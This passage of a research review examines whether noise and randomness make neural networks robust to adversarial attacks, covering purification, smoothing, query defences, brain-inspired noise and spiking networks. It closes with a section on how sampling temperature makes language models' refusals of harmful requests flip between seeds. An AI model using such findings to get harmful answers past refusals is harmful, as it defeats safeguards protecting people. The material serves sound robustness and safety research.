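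A proof for stored noise would need many more stored draws. In the theorem from *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, the number of draws has to grow with the logarithm of the number of changes the attacker can choose from. If an attacker can move each value of a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8 brightness levels either way, there are 17^3072 possible changes. The natural logarithm of that is about 8,700, which suggests that a proof would take thousands of draws.

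### Does purification work, or did the attacks fail?

DiffPure's rise from 67% to 88% has two possible explanations. Fresh noise may protect images in the same way as the coin toss, because a change that works under one noise pattern fails under another. Or the changing noise may only have disrupted the attack's search for a change that works.

The result for two alternating patterns suggests that the attack was weak. An attacker could ignore one pattern and attack only the other, leaving 67% of answers correct whenever that one came up. Even if the ignored pattern never led to an error, average accuracy would be (67 + 100)/2 = 83.5%. The actual attack left 83%, so it did hardly better than this simple strategy would at its worst. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured DiffPure's accuracy on clean images at 89% in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*. With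 that figure in place of 100%, the simple strategy would leave 78%, beating the attack that Lucas and colleagues ran. The 88% under fresh noise is also close to the clean accuracy, so the attack had almost no effect there.

Diffusion purification was less accurate under stronger attacks. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 70.6% under its designers' own attack, but *DiffAttack* (2023) reduced it to 46.9%. Using 20-step PGD, Liu and colleagues found that averaging the gradient over ten draws instead of one cut DiffPure's accuracy from 69% to 56%. Three related systems each lost 12 or 13 points.

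Purification is hard to attack partly because the diffusion model runs dozens of times in a row, and computing an exact gradient through all those runs takes a great deal of memory. *ADBM* (2024) judged earlier tests of DiffPure inadequate. Its own test used many steps and draws, and saved memory by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them. Such tests take a lot of computation. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) used 200 PGD steps with 20 draws each, or 4,000 gradient computations per image, and tested only 512 images. With 512 images, a measured accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

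Liu and colleagues also tested how much of the remaining protection depends on the attacker not knowing the noise. DiffPure normally adds noise at the start and again, in small amounts, during denoising. They compared a version that did both with one that added noise only at the start. An attacker who knew the starting noise removed almost all the robustness of the start-only version. The version that did both kept much of its robustness until the attacker also knew the later noise.

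This may explain the conflict with Lucas and colleagues, who found that most of the robustness remained when the noise was fixed. They describe the starting noise as DiffPure's only random part. If resetting the seed fixed only that noise, their "deterministic" version was still random, and its 67% would agree with Liu and colleagues' results. Weak gradients could also have contributed. Liu and colleagues' experiment accounts for both sources of noise, so it is better evidence about where the protection comes from.

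Their explanation is that each noise pattern has its own most damaging direction, and the average gradient does not point exactly along any of them. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a further reason to doubt that purification removes the attacker's change. On CIFAR-10, it found that purified images were consistently farther from the clean originals than the attacked images were.

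Not knowing the noise does hinder an attacker, so the remaining 47–56% accuracy is at least partly real. But deterministic networks do better. The strongest adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks listed for comparison in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) keep 74–75% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. These networks need enormous amounts of training, while purification can protect an existing classifier.

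Purification does much worse when the attacker can make smooth, large-scale changes to the image. *TARO* (2026) tested the DiffBreak attack, which keeps its changes close to the patterns in natural photographs, so a denoiser tends to leave them in place. A version of DiffPure and a one-step denoiser both fell to 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, even though the attacker had to average over 20 draws. This attack limits visible difference instead of L2 or L-infinity distance, so its results aren't directly comparable with the others.

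### Attackers who can try again

All these accuracies are for one answer per altered image. An attacker who can send the same image repeatedly has an advantage that Lucas and colleagues call the Nag Factor. Let p(x) be the chance that a random system answers input x correctly. Its accuracy against an attacker who tries N times is the average of p(x)^N over the test inputs. If p(x) is 0.99 for every input, accuracy falls from 99% on one try to 37% over 100 tries.

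If the system instead draws its noise once and keeps it, it is always right or always wrong on a given input. The stored noise was drawn at random, so the expected share of inputs the system gets right is the average of p(x), however often the attacker tries. Since p(x)^N is never larger than p(x), the fixed system does at least as well on average. Lucas and colleagues state this as if it held for every input, but it holds only on average. If the stored noise is bad for one image, the fixed system fails on it immediately, while the random system would probably get it right.

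How much accuracy a system loses over repeated tries depends on how its errors are spread over inputs. If it is always right on 99% of inputs and always wrong on the rest, its accuracy stays at 99% however many tries an attacker makes. Voting over noisy copies of each input brings a system closer to this case. In a two-class problem, if 70% of an image's noisy copies get the right label, a vote of 100 copies fails about twice in 100,000 predictions, compared with about 38% of the time if only 52% do. Repeated tries are therefore mainly a danger for images near a tie. Lucas and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped them into votes of different sizes. Smoothing with fresh noise lost accuracy as the number of tries grew, and did worse than the version with fixed noise even with votes of 100.

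A defender could derive the seed from the image, so that the same image always gets the same noise. But the attacker could then get different noise by changing one pixel by one brightness level.

A deterministic system has the opposite weakness, because an attacker who finds one mistake can repeat it indefinitely. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, considers a classifier with a 2% error rate. An attacker who sends ordinary images needs about 50 tries on average to find one it misclassifies. If the attacker then sends that image for the rest of 10,000 queries, the error rate rises to 99.5%. With a random classifier that gets the image wrong 60% of the time, the same attack would produce an error rate of only about 60%.

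Randomness therefore helps against an attacker who needs the same trick to work every time, but hurts against one who needs it to work only once. The consequences of a failed attempt matter too. In one of Goodfellow's examples, someone wears patterned glasses to fool the face recognition at a guarded entrance. A guard may arrest anyone the system rejects, so the attacker has few chances to try again. Someone uploading fake images from anonymous accounts can fail many times without penalty. Goodfellow thinks random noise from an unchanging distribution is still too predictable, and recommends research on models that keep changing after deployment.

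### When the attacker sees only the answers

Random noise gives clearer protection against black-box attackers. Many online classifiers return a probability for each class. An attacker can make a small change to an image, check whether the gap between the top two probabilities has narrowed, and keep the change if it has. Each change has a tiny effect, which noise can hide. Suppose a change narrows the gap by 0.001, and each answer has a random error with standard deviation 0.01. The attacker would have to average about 200 answers before the change and 200 after it just to reduce the error to the size of the effect.

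*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) compares several defences of this kind. Two add Gaussian noise, either to the input or to the raw class scores. Random logit scaling, which Dashtbani and colleagues introduced in 2026, multiplies all the raw scores by one random number, so the top class never changes. The paper's own defence, GCD, is deterministic. It alters the returned probabilities so that an attacker who follows them moves in the wrong direction, and it also leaves the top class unchanged.

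The table shows how often four attacks succeeded on a CIFAR-10 network within 1,000 queries. The Square attack tries random square patches, the Sign attack estimates only the signs of the gradient, and the sparse attack replaces a few pixels.

| Defence | Square, L2 | Square, L-infinity | Sign, L-infinity | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 79.8% |
| Input noise | 24.9% | 80.5% | 66.5% | 82.9% |
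| Output noise | 21.0% | 64.1% | 38.8% | 68.6% |
| Random logit scaling | 12.8% | 47.3% | 21.1% | 51.8% |
| GCD (deterministic) | 4.2% | 30.7% | 14.5% | 38.6% |

Every random defence made most of the attacks less successful, but GCD did better than all of them in these four tests. GCD also did best in one of two further tests on the same network, and random logit scaling did best in the other. So misleading the attacker doesn't require randomness, at least on this network. The results were more mixed for a vision transformer on ImageNet, where the Square L2 attack succeeded 10.3% of the time against random logit scaling and 12.4% of the time against GCD.

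GCD also distorts the probabilities more than noise does. On ImageNet, it moved an average of 29% of the total probability between classes, compared with about 6% for input noise. That is a serious drawback if the service's customers rely on the confidence scores.

Javeri and colleagues then let the attacker average ten answers to each query. This succeeded on 36.2% of images against random scaling and 24.0% against GCD, as expected, because averaging removes random errors but not a consistent bias. Another attack, which reverses direction when it stops making progress, succeeded on 30.1% of images against GCD. Neither of these supposedly adaptive attacks exploits how GCD works. Javeri and colleagues treat 30.1% as GCD's worst case, but the ordinary Square L-infinity attack had already reached 33.8% against it on the same kind of network.

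A more basic limit is that GCD and random logit scaling never change the top class, so every adversarial example that fools the original classifier still fools the defended one. These defences only make the examples harder to find, which is gradient masking by design. They do not interfere with an attack that uses only the top class, and Javeri and colleagues did not test one. An attacker could also prepare adversarial images on a similar network and send only the finished ones. Gao and colleagues add that an attacker may be able to work out a random transformation from the classifier's answers and then average over it on their own computer, unless the defender keeps changing it.

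A company that can limit or charge for queries may still benefit from raising the number an attack needs. In their plain-language summary, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, Gao and colleagues accept that random defences make black-box attacks harder, but say they found no evidence that random preprocessing works against white-box attacks.

### Two recent defences and the attacks on them

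In *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe their method as fighting noise with noise, but the version they mainly tested uses no random draws. The system shifts the image by every whole number of pixels up to a limit, realigns the network's internal features, and averages them. A limit of three pixels in each direction gives 49 copies.

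Lao and colleagues added the method to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Against 100 steps of PGD, it raised accuracy from 46.4% to 55.2% when the attacker ignored the defence, but only to 52.4% when the attacker's gradient included every shift, so about a third of the gain disappeared. Against AutoAttack, it raised accuracy from 44.1% to 49.8%, but this attacker ignored the shifts. Accuracy was still lower than under PGD with the shifts included, so an AutoAttack that included them would probably reduce it further.

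Habibi and colleagues argue that attacking the full system is impractical because it takes 10.6 gigabytes of memory for one ImageNet-sized picture. That would hardly stop a determined attacker, since the graphics card they used in their experiments has 48 gigabytes.

Habibi and colleagues built a network of coupled oscillators, loosely inspired by the brain, with random starting states. They trained it without adversarial examples. Its accuracy was 86.8% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 76.6% under the version of AutoAttack for random systems, with 20 draws per gradient. That would put it above the best adversarially trained networks, with a small fraction of the computation for training.

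A simpler attack, using adversarial examples made against an ordinary network, did more damage and cut the oscillator network's accuracy to 70.6%. An attacker with full knowledge of a system can always use examples made elsewhere, so a white-box attack that does less damage has missed some of the network's errors. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge this and say that stronger attacks may lower accuracy further. They also report that accuracy under PGD kept falling as they added steps, which suggests that the gradients carry some useful information. Still, the evidence supports an accuracy under attack of at most 70.6%, and an attacker who tried both methods on each image might lower it further.

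The randomness seems to contribute little. A version of the network with fixed starting states and slightly different training settings scored 76.8%. That version would also be easier to test thoroughly. AutoAttack's standard version, for deterministic systems, has four attacks, including Square, which needs no gradients, while its version for randomized systems has only two, both based on gradients. An evaluator could also run Lucas and colleagues' grid search on the fixed network to look for errors that gradient-based attacks miss.

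## What does noise do in brains and in networks modelled on them?

A neuron rarely responds to the same stimulus in exactly the same way twice, which neuroscientists call trial-to-trial variability. For example, a neuron in an animal's visual cortex may fire three spikes (brief electrical pulses sent to other neurons) one time the animal sees a picture and none the next. Animals still recognize objects reliably, and the tiny changes that fool artificial networks don't seem to fool them, so some engineers have imitated this variability by injecting noise into their networks. How closely the injected noise resembles the brain's variability depends on what causes that variability.

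### Where the variability comes from

Some noise in the brain is physical chance, whose sources Faisal, Selen and Wolpert reviewed in *Noise in the Nervous System* (2008). Light and other stimuli fluctuate before a sense organ detects them. According to *Cell anatomy and network input explain differences* (2023), the channels in a neuron's membrane open at random, which shifts when the neuron fires. Chance also affects the release of the chemicals that carry signals between neurons. *Effect of noise in processing of visual information* (2010) puts the variation in spike timing at a few milliseconds or less. Variation this small could still matter, because neurons in the cortex can detect whether spikes arrive together on that timescale.

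Random molecular events may not explain the large variation in neurons' firing rates. Carandini (2004), in *Amplification of Trial-to-Trial Response Variability by Neurons in Visual Cortex*, measured neurons' membrane voltage while showing the same stimulus repeatedly. The voltage varied little from trial to trial, but the firing rate varied a lot. Carandini attributes the difference to the firing threshold, the voltage a neuron must reach before it fires.

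Suppose a stimulus raises a neuron's voltage by 16 millivolts on average, with a standard deviation of 1 millivolt, and the neuron needs a rise of 15 to fire. If it fires 10 spikes a second for each millivolt above the threshold, its average rate is about 11 spikes a second, with a standard deviation of about 9. A 6% variation in the voltage rise therefore produces an 80% variation in the firing rate, even though the threshold is fixed.

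Other variability comes from things the experimenter didn't control. *Identification of interacting neural populations* (2023) distinguishes at least four kinds of sources, including small differences between repetitions, such as where the eye is pointing. *Neural variability, or lack thereof* (2013) objects to the word "noise" because using it means assuming that we know what a neuron is for. For example, neurons in the primary visual cortex, or V1, can take part in mental imagery when the eyes are closed, so an experimenter who didn't know this would record a lot of apparent noise.

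### How noise can help a weak signal

Noise can make a faint signal easier to detect, an effect called stochastic resonance. McDonnell and Abbott (2009), in *What Is Stochastic Resonance?*, define it broadly as any case where a nonlinear system gives a better output with noise than without. The physicist Roberto Benzi first used the name in 1980 for a proposed explanation of the timing of the ice ages.

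Suppose a unit fires whenever its input exceeds a threshold of 1, and the signal swings between +0.8 and −0.8. Without noise, the unit never fires, so its output contains no trace of the signal. If we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the unit fires at the signal's peak when the noise exceeds 0.2, and at the trough when it exceeds 1.8. The difference between the two firing probabilities measures how well the output follows the signal.

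| Noise level σ | Chance of firing at the peak | Chance of firing at the trough | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

The difference is largest, at 0.39, when σ is about 0.85. With less noise the unit misses too many peaks, and with more it fires almost as often at the trough as at the peak.

*Stochastic Resonance in Organic Electronic Devices* (2022) describes an experiment in which Douglass and colleagues demonstrated the effect in crayfish. They applied weak pulses to touch-sensitive cells in the animal's tail and recorded the cells' spikes. When they added noise to the pulses, the signal stood out more clearly from the background in the cells' output. This shows that a real neuron can benefit from noise, but not that crayfish use their own internal noise in this way, because the experimenters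 supplied the noise.

A single unit with an adjustable threshold wouldn't need the noise. If the threshold in the example moves from 1 to 0, the unit fires at every peak and never at a trough, so the difference is 1. Adding noise with σ = 1 would then reduce it to 0.58. McDonnell and Abbott accept that the benefit depends on some part of the system being set suboptimally, but argue that neither engineering nor evolution produces ideal systems, since both involve trade-offs between goals.

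Noise can do more for a group of neurons, because it can make the number that fire reflect the strength of the signal. If 100 neurons all have a threshold of 0 and there is no noise, they all fire for any positive signal, whether it is 0.2 or 0.8. If each neuron has its own noise with σ = 1, about 58 of them fire at 0.2 and about 79 at 0.8. But different thresholds would achieve this without noise. With 100 thresholds spread evenly from −1 to 1, 60 neurons always fire at 0.2 and 90 at 0.8.

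### Does the brain use its variability?

McDonnell and Abbott argue that it would be more surprising if the brain did not exploit randomness than if it did. If stochastic resonance means any useful role for randomness, they think the brain almost certainly relies on it, though this is hard to prove. If it means only the original case, where noise helps a system detect a weak, regularly repeating signal, they think it is an open question whether the brain uses it. They also accept that some variability probably has no function and that the brain has to filter it out.

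A different theory treats the variability as information about uncertainty. Orbán and colleagues developed it for the visual cortex in 2016, and *Device Stochasticity Directly Implements Bayesian Sampling in Spiking Neurons* (Zheng, Liu and Yang, 2026) summarizes the wider theory. If a blurred shape has a 70% chance of being a cat and a 30% chance of being a dog, a network could represent this by settling into its "cat" pattern of activity 70% of the time and its "dog" pattern the rest. Each pattern is then a sample from a probability distribution, and other parts of the brain could judge the uncertainty from how much the patterns vary. If the theory is right, responses should vary less when the picture is clear.

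Also, much of the variability may not be random. Stringer and colleagues reported in 2019 that running and facial movements account for a substantial part of the activity in a mouse's visual cortex. That activity would look like noise to an experimenter who recorded only the picture on the screen.

Beck and colleagues argued in *Not Noisy, Just Wrong* (2012) that imperfect inference can make behaviour look random too. For example, someone judging the average of ten numbers might always give the first few too much weight. They would give the same answer whenever they saw the same numbers in the same order. But an experimenter who groups the trials by their true average will see different answers within each group, and may blame noise in the brain.

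These explanations can all be partly true, but they have different consequences for engineers. If the brain exploits physical chance, a random number generator is a reasonable substitute. If the brain is sampling, the noise has to reflect how uncertain each image is, and adding independent noise to every unit doesn't do that. If the variability is mostly unmeasured signal, injected noise copies only its appearance. The noise might still make an artificial network more robust, but not because of its resemblance to the brain.

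### A network with a simulated visual cortex

The best-known test of brain-like noise is VOneNet, an image classifier whose first stage imitates V1. *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques and colleagues, 2020) first compared 30 existing networks with recordings from 102 neurons in macaque V1. The better a network's internal activity predicted the neurons' responses, the more accurate it tended to be under weak attacks (a correlation of 0.85). This suggested that making a network more like V1 might make it more robust.

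They therefore replaced the first block of a standard network with a fixed model of V1, which works in three steps:

1. A set of filters responds to stripes of particular widths and orientations. The researchers drew the filters' settings from measurements of real neurons, and training doesn't change them.
2. Half of the 512 channels imitate V1's "simple" cells, which respond to stripes in a particular position. The other half imitate "complex" cells, which respond wherever the stripes fall within a small area.
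3. The model adds independent Gaussian noise to each unit, with a variance equal to the unit's activation. This imitates V1 neurons in awake monkeys, whose spike counts have a variance roughly equal to their mean.

Dapello and colleagues scaled the activations to match the number of spikes a V1 neuron fires in 25 milliseconds, which averages 0.324 in response to a stimulus. A unit with that activation gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.57, which is larger than the response. The noise stays on during training and prediction, and the rest of the network trains on ImageNet in the usual way.

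The team attacked the network with PGD, using two budgets for each of three distance measures. The budgets were small. The two L-infinity budgets, for example, let each value change by at most a quarter of a brightness level and one full level, respectively. At each step, the team averaged the gradient over ten noise draws. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the attack results averaged over all six settings. The first four rows are the paper's results, and the last is calculated from the changes it reports for a version trained without noise.

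| Network | Clean images | Corrupted images | Weak white-box attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 75.6 | 38.8 | 16.4 |
| Trained on specially chosen noise and restyled images | 74.1 | 52.6 | 17.3 |
| Adversarially trained | 62.4 | 32.3 | 52.3 |
| VOneNet | 71.7 | 40.0 | 51.1 |
| VOneNet without noise | 74.3 | 41.5 | 20.5 |

VOneNet was nearly as robust to these attacks as the adversarially trained network. It was also much more accurate on clean images and didn't need the extra computation that adversarial training requires. On corrupted images, it beat the ordinary network by only 1.2 points. The network trained on noise and restyled images did far better on corrupted images, but it had almost no protection against attack.

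Removing the noise lowered accuracy under attack by 30.6 points, but raised it by 1.5 points on corrupted images and 2.6 points on clean ones. The V1 filters alone therefore gave very little protection against attack. They accounted for all of the improvement on corrupted images, which the noise partly cancelled.

But when Dapello and colleagues added the same noise alone, after the first block of an ordinary ResNet-50, they got less than half of VOneNet's total improvement on attacks and corruptions combined. They don't know why the filters and the noise work so well together. One possibility is that an ordinary network can learn to produce larger activations in its first block, so that the noise matters less, while VOneNet's fixed filters prevent this.

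Resemblance to the brain doesn't explain the result by itself. The V1 model predicts the monkey recordings about equally well with or without noise, but the two versions differ enormously in how well they withstand attacks. Dapello and colleagues acknowledge that the link between similarity to V1 and robustness is still far from clear.

### How much of the gain needs noise at run time?

Much of VOneNet's protection comes from training with noise. When Dapello and colleagues switched the noise off in the trained network, both during the attack and during classification of the attacked images, more than half of the gain in robustness remained. Noise that was switched off could not have scrambled the attacker's gradients, so the later layers must have learned to depend less on small differences in the V1 block's output. Noise on the input has a similar effect, training a network to have a gentler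 slope.

The rest of the gain disappears when the noise is removed. As with DiffPure, that part of the gain could reflect either real protection or a weakened attack. Dapello and colleagues checked that accuracy fell to 0% as the attack budget grew and that the attack improved with more steps, so the gradients were at least useful to the attack. VOneNet answers from one noise draw, so the 51.1% is its accuracy on a single try, and repeated tries would lower it.

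In *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025) tested a slightly modified VOneNet against stronger attacks, using 64 steps of PGD on 5,000 images. The table shows accuracy in percent for different L-infinity budgets. Their own network, EVNet, adds a noisy model of the retina and of the relay station between the eye and the cortex.

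| Largest change to any value | Ordinary ResNet-50 | VOneNet | EVNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of a brightness level | 23.4 | 62.6 | 62.7 |
| 1 level | 0.4 | 30.4 | 38.8 |
| 4 levels | 0.2 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 16 levels | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

VOneNet has almost no protection left at 4/255, a common budget for testing ImageNet defences. Piper and colleagues tested 500 images with a budget of one level and found that averaging the gradient over 64 draws instead of ten made little difference. The original attack therefore seems to have averaged over enough draws, and the main weakness of the 2020 result is its small budgets.

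Adversarial training holds up better than VOneNet as the attack budget grows. Across Piper and colleagues' 12 attacks, six weak and six strong, an adversarially trained network averaged 31.3% accuracy and VOneNet 26.1%. VOneNet averaged less than 2% on the strong attacks. If the adversarially trained network still scored about 52% on the weak attacks, as it did in 2020, it must have averaged about 10% on the strong ones. However, the adversarially trained network was much worse on corrupted images, scoring 32.5% against VOneNet's 40.4%.

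Piper and colleagues also found that noise improves accuracy under attack but lowers clean accuracy. They removed the noise from EVNet's early stage and increased it in the V1 stage to compensate. Accuracy under the six weakest attacks fell from 53.8% to 48.5%, while clean accuracy rose from 70.5% to 72.6%. Accuracy on corrupted images stayed at 41.9%.

They then tried combining several noisy passes through EVNet. Averaging the final scores slightly improved accuracy on clean and corrupted images. Averaging the activations soon after the V1 stage mostly reduced accuracy, probably because the later layers had learned to expect noisy activations. The team did not test either version under attack because it required too much computation, so it is still unclear whether combining passes would make EVNet more robust to attacks, as voting does for smoothing.

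### How noise can hide a small attack

Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, offer a geometric explanation. As in randomized smoothing, the explanation relies on overlapping clouds of noise, but each point in a cloud is a set of activations in one layer instead of a noisy image. If an attack shifts the cloud only a little compared with its width, the later layers often can't distinguish the attacked image from the original. But heavier noise also makes the clouds of different classes, such as cats and dogs, overlap, so the network can't distinguish those either.

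Suppose the clouds are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the attack shifts a cloud by a distance of 1, and the centres of two equally common classes are 6 apart. The difference between the original and shifted clouds limits the attack to raising the chance of error by at most 2Φ(1/(2σ)) − 1. Without an attack, the lowest possible error rate for telling the classes apart from one draw is Φ(−6/(2σ)).

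| Noise level σ | Most that the attack can add to the chance of error | Lowest possible error rate without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68 points | 0.0% |
| 2 | 20 points | 6.7% |
| 6 | 7 points | 31% |

The middle row gives the best compromise of the three. The limit on the attack is a worst case. A classifier with its boundary midway between the two classes would withstand a shift of 1 without any noise. The noise therefore protects a network whose later layers put the boundary too close to some images or left narrow regions of error around them.

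To test the overlap idea, Dapello, Feather and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate a network's noisy responses to a clean input from its responses to attacked versions of that input. They tested networks with a V1-like stage and a speech network. The classifier failed more often when the attack was weaker, and weak attacks also did little harm to the networks' accuracy. Adding more noise to a CIFAR-10 network increased the overlap and lowered its accuracy on clean images, but its accuracy under attack was highest at an intermediate level of noise.

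This evidence fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. The later layers of a network are not linear, so they might separate clouds that a linear classifier can't. To address this, the researchers also used a measure based on the distances between responses, and they suggest more sophisticated methods for future work.

The same study found that adversarial training instead keeps the attacked versions of an image close together as they pass through the network's layers. In VOneNet they spread out, as they do in an undefended network, but the noise also spreads the responses to the clean image.

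Experiments with the speech network helped separate the effects of noise during training from those of noise at run time. The network had to recognize which of 793 words was in the middle of a two-second recording, with Gaussian noise added just after a stage that imitates the inner ear. The attack averaged its gradient over eight draws of the noise. With noise both in training and at run time, the network was only slightly less accurate under attack than an adversarially trained one. With noise in training only, it kept a significant part of the gain in robustness, and the geometry of its responses resembled that of the adversarially trained network. Noise during training therefore seems to make the later layers less sensitive, while noise at run time adds the protection that comes from overlapping clouds of responses.

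### Matching the noise to the damage

VOneNet adds independent noise to each unit, but in the brain some neurons tend to vary together. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether correlated noise works better. The team trained a small network to recognize items of clothing in 28-by-28 greyscale images, then recorded how the activations in one layer changed when they damaged or attacked the images. From these changes they calculated a covariance matrix, which gives how much each unit varies and how strongly each pair of units varies together. They injected Gaussian noise with the same covariance, froze the network up to that layer, and retrained the later layers on clean images.

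The noise is therefore strongest in the directions in which damage usually pushes the activations, and weaker in the directions that distinguish the classes. The later layers learn to ignore the directions with the most noise. For comparison, the team also tried uncorrelated noise whose strength varied from unit to unit, and unstructured noise of equal strength in every unit, keeping the total variance the same throughout. The table gives accuracy in percent. AutoPGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

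| Test | Correlated noise | Uncorrelated, varying strength | Unstructured noise | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD, budget 0.16 | 33 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Square attack, budget 0.16 | 75 | 71 | 59 | 6 |
| Motion blur | 64 | 29 | 29 | 30 |
| Rotation | 63 | 31 | 30 | 28 |
| Brightness | 84 | 61 | 44 | 57 |
| Elastic distortion | 77 | 79 | 79 | 79 |

Correlated noise helped much more than unstructured noise in most tests. Unstructured noise gave almost no benefit against motion blur and rotation. The paper's text gives higher AutoPGD figures at nearly the same budget, 55% for correlated noise and 24% for unstructured noise, but correlated noise is still well ahead. These results make it less likely that noise helps only by adding variation, and suggest that its direction matters.

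The comparison favours correlated noise because Preble and colleagues built the noise from the same kind and strength of damage that they used in the test, so they had to know in advance what the network would face. Most of the gains failed to transfer between corruptions, but they transferred better between attacks. Noise built from one white-box attack worked about equally well against the others, and noise built from images with ordinary Gaussian noise was nearly as good. Under AutoPGD with a budget of 0.18, the noise built from Gaussian-noised images did better, at 33% against 25% for noise built from AutoPGD itself.

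Adversarial training still gave better protection. Under PGD with a budget of 0.1, the adversarially trained network scored 74% and the network with correlated noise 57%. Preble and colleagues present their method as a proof of concept.

The attack results may also overstate the protection, because the paper's main text doesn't describe averaging the attacks over noise draws. The correlated noise is strongest in the directions that attacks use, so it may disturb their gradients more than unstructured noise does. That could explain part of the gap between 33% and 4%, but not the gains on blur and rotation, because those tests don't use gradients to search for errors.

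### Networks that communicate in spikes

Spiking neural networks imitate the brain more closely than standard neural networks do. Each unit adds up its inputs over time, sends a spike when the total passes a threshold, and then resets the total. The total also decays between inputs, at a rate set by a number called the time constant.

Random spiking networks can tolerate faults in their own parts. *Exploiting noise as a resource for computation and learning* (Ma, Yan and Tang, 2023) compared networks with and without internal noise while randomly disturbing their spikes. At the highest level of disturbance, one noisy network scored 59% and its deterministic counterpart scored 40%. Zheng and colleagues trained a network with random firing thresholds to read handwritten digits, then added heavy noise to its weights. It still got 96% right, while an ordinary spiking network got 27%. Neither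 disturbance was an attack. The noisy networks in both studies had trained with internal randomness, so it isn't surprising that they coped better with more of it.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Random heterogeneous spiking neural network for adversarial defense*, tested a random spiking network against deliberate attacks. They drew a new time constant for every neuron at every time step and also used adversarial training. Their attacks could change each value of a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8 brightness levels, much more than in the original VOneNet tests. The table shows accuracy in percent after 50 attack steps. For random networks, the attacks averaged the gradient over ten draws.

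| Time constants | Clean images | PGD | AutoPGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for all neurons | 89.6 | 41.1 | 26.4 |
| Learned separately for each neuron, then fixed | 89.4 | 41.3 | 26.5 |
| Random | 90.2 | 40.4 | 38.7 |

Giving the neurons different but fixed time constants had no effect, so Wang and colleagues credit the improvement to randomness. But the improvement appears only under AutoPGD. Under ordinary PGD, the random network did slightly worse than the deterministic one.

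The random network may simply have been harder for AutoPGD to attack. AutoPGD reduces its step size when it stops making progress, and noise makes progress difficult to judge. AutoPGD did far more damage than PGD to the fixed networks, but hardly more to the random one. AutoAttack is normally stronger than PGD too, yet in a separate test of the random network it left 47.8% accuracy, while ten steps of PGD left 44.9%. An attack better suited to noise might therefore close much of the gap between 38.7% and 26.4%. But Wang and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off once they averaged more than ten draws, so more averaging alone probably wouldn't be enough.

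The averaging did expose larger weaknesses in other random defences. Wang and colleagues tested three that inject randomness into non-spiking networks. One, which uses random weights, scored 65.5% under 20 steps of PGD without averaging and 27.3% with it. In the same test, the random spiking network fell only from 43.5% to 40.2%.

Wang and colleagues also tried learning the variance of the noise during training. Training pushed it towards zero, which removed most of the protection, so they had to set it by hand. Ordinary training rewards correct answers on the training examples, and the noise evidently made those examples harder to get right.

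Finally, they examined the adversarial examples that had fooled the random network. Most attacks depended heavily on which time constants were drawn, and the gradients from two draws usually pointed in quite different directions. But the examples that succeeded tended to work across many sets of time constants, so the randomness gave no effective protection against them.

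## Does noise make language models safer or less predictable?

Most language models use random numbers even when nobody is trying to make them more robust, because that is how they choose their words. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives every possible next token i a raw score zᵢ, and the software draws one of them with probability

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

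T is the temperature. A high temperature evens out the probabilities, while a low one gives nearly all the probability to the highest-scoring token. At temperature zero, the software always picks that token.

Suppose a model responding to a harmful request is choosing between a token that begins a refusal, with a score of 4, and one that begins an answer, with a score of 1. The chance of beginning an answer is 4.7% at T = 1, 0.25% at T = 0.5 and zero at T = 0. The first few tokens strongly affect the rest of the response, because the model chooses each new token based on those it has already written.

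Engineers can also inject noise into the prompt, by randomly altering some of its characters, or into the model's activations or weights. These kinds of noise affect safety very differently.

### How often refusals change

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion weights. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model then labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label. The table shows the percentage of requests whose label changed between seeds at a single temperature.

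| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 |

The changes at temperature zero come from accidental nondeterminism and from inconsistent labelling.

Many of the changes were between a refusal and a partial answer, which is less alarming than a switch from refusing to helping. Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of requests changed label, but this falls to 11.4% if partial answers count as refusals. The changes were also concentrated in requests about copyrighted material. Larsen calls a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies share a label. By that standard, 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22% of requests about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. Much of the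 instability therefore concerns whether reproducing a text is harmful at all.

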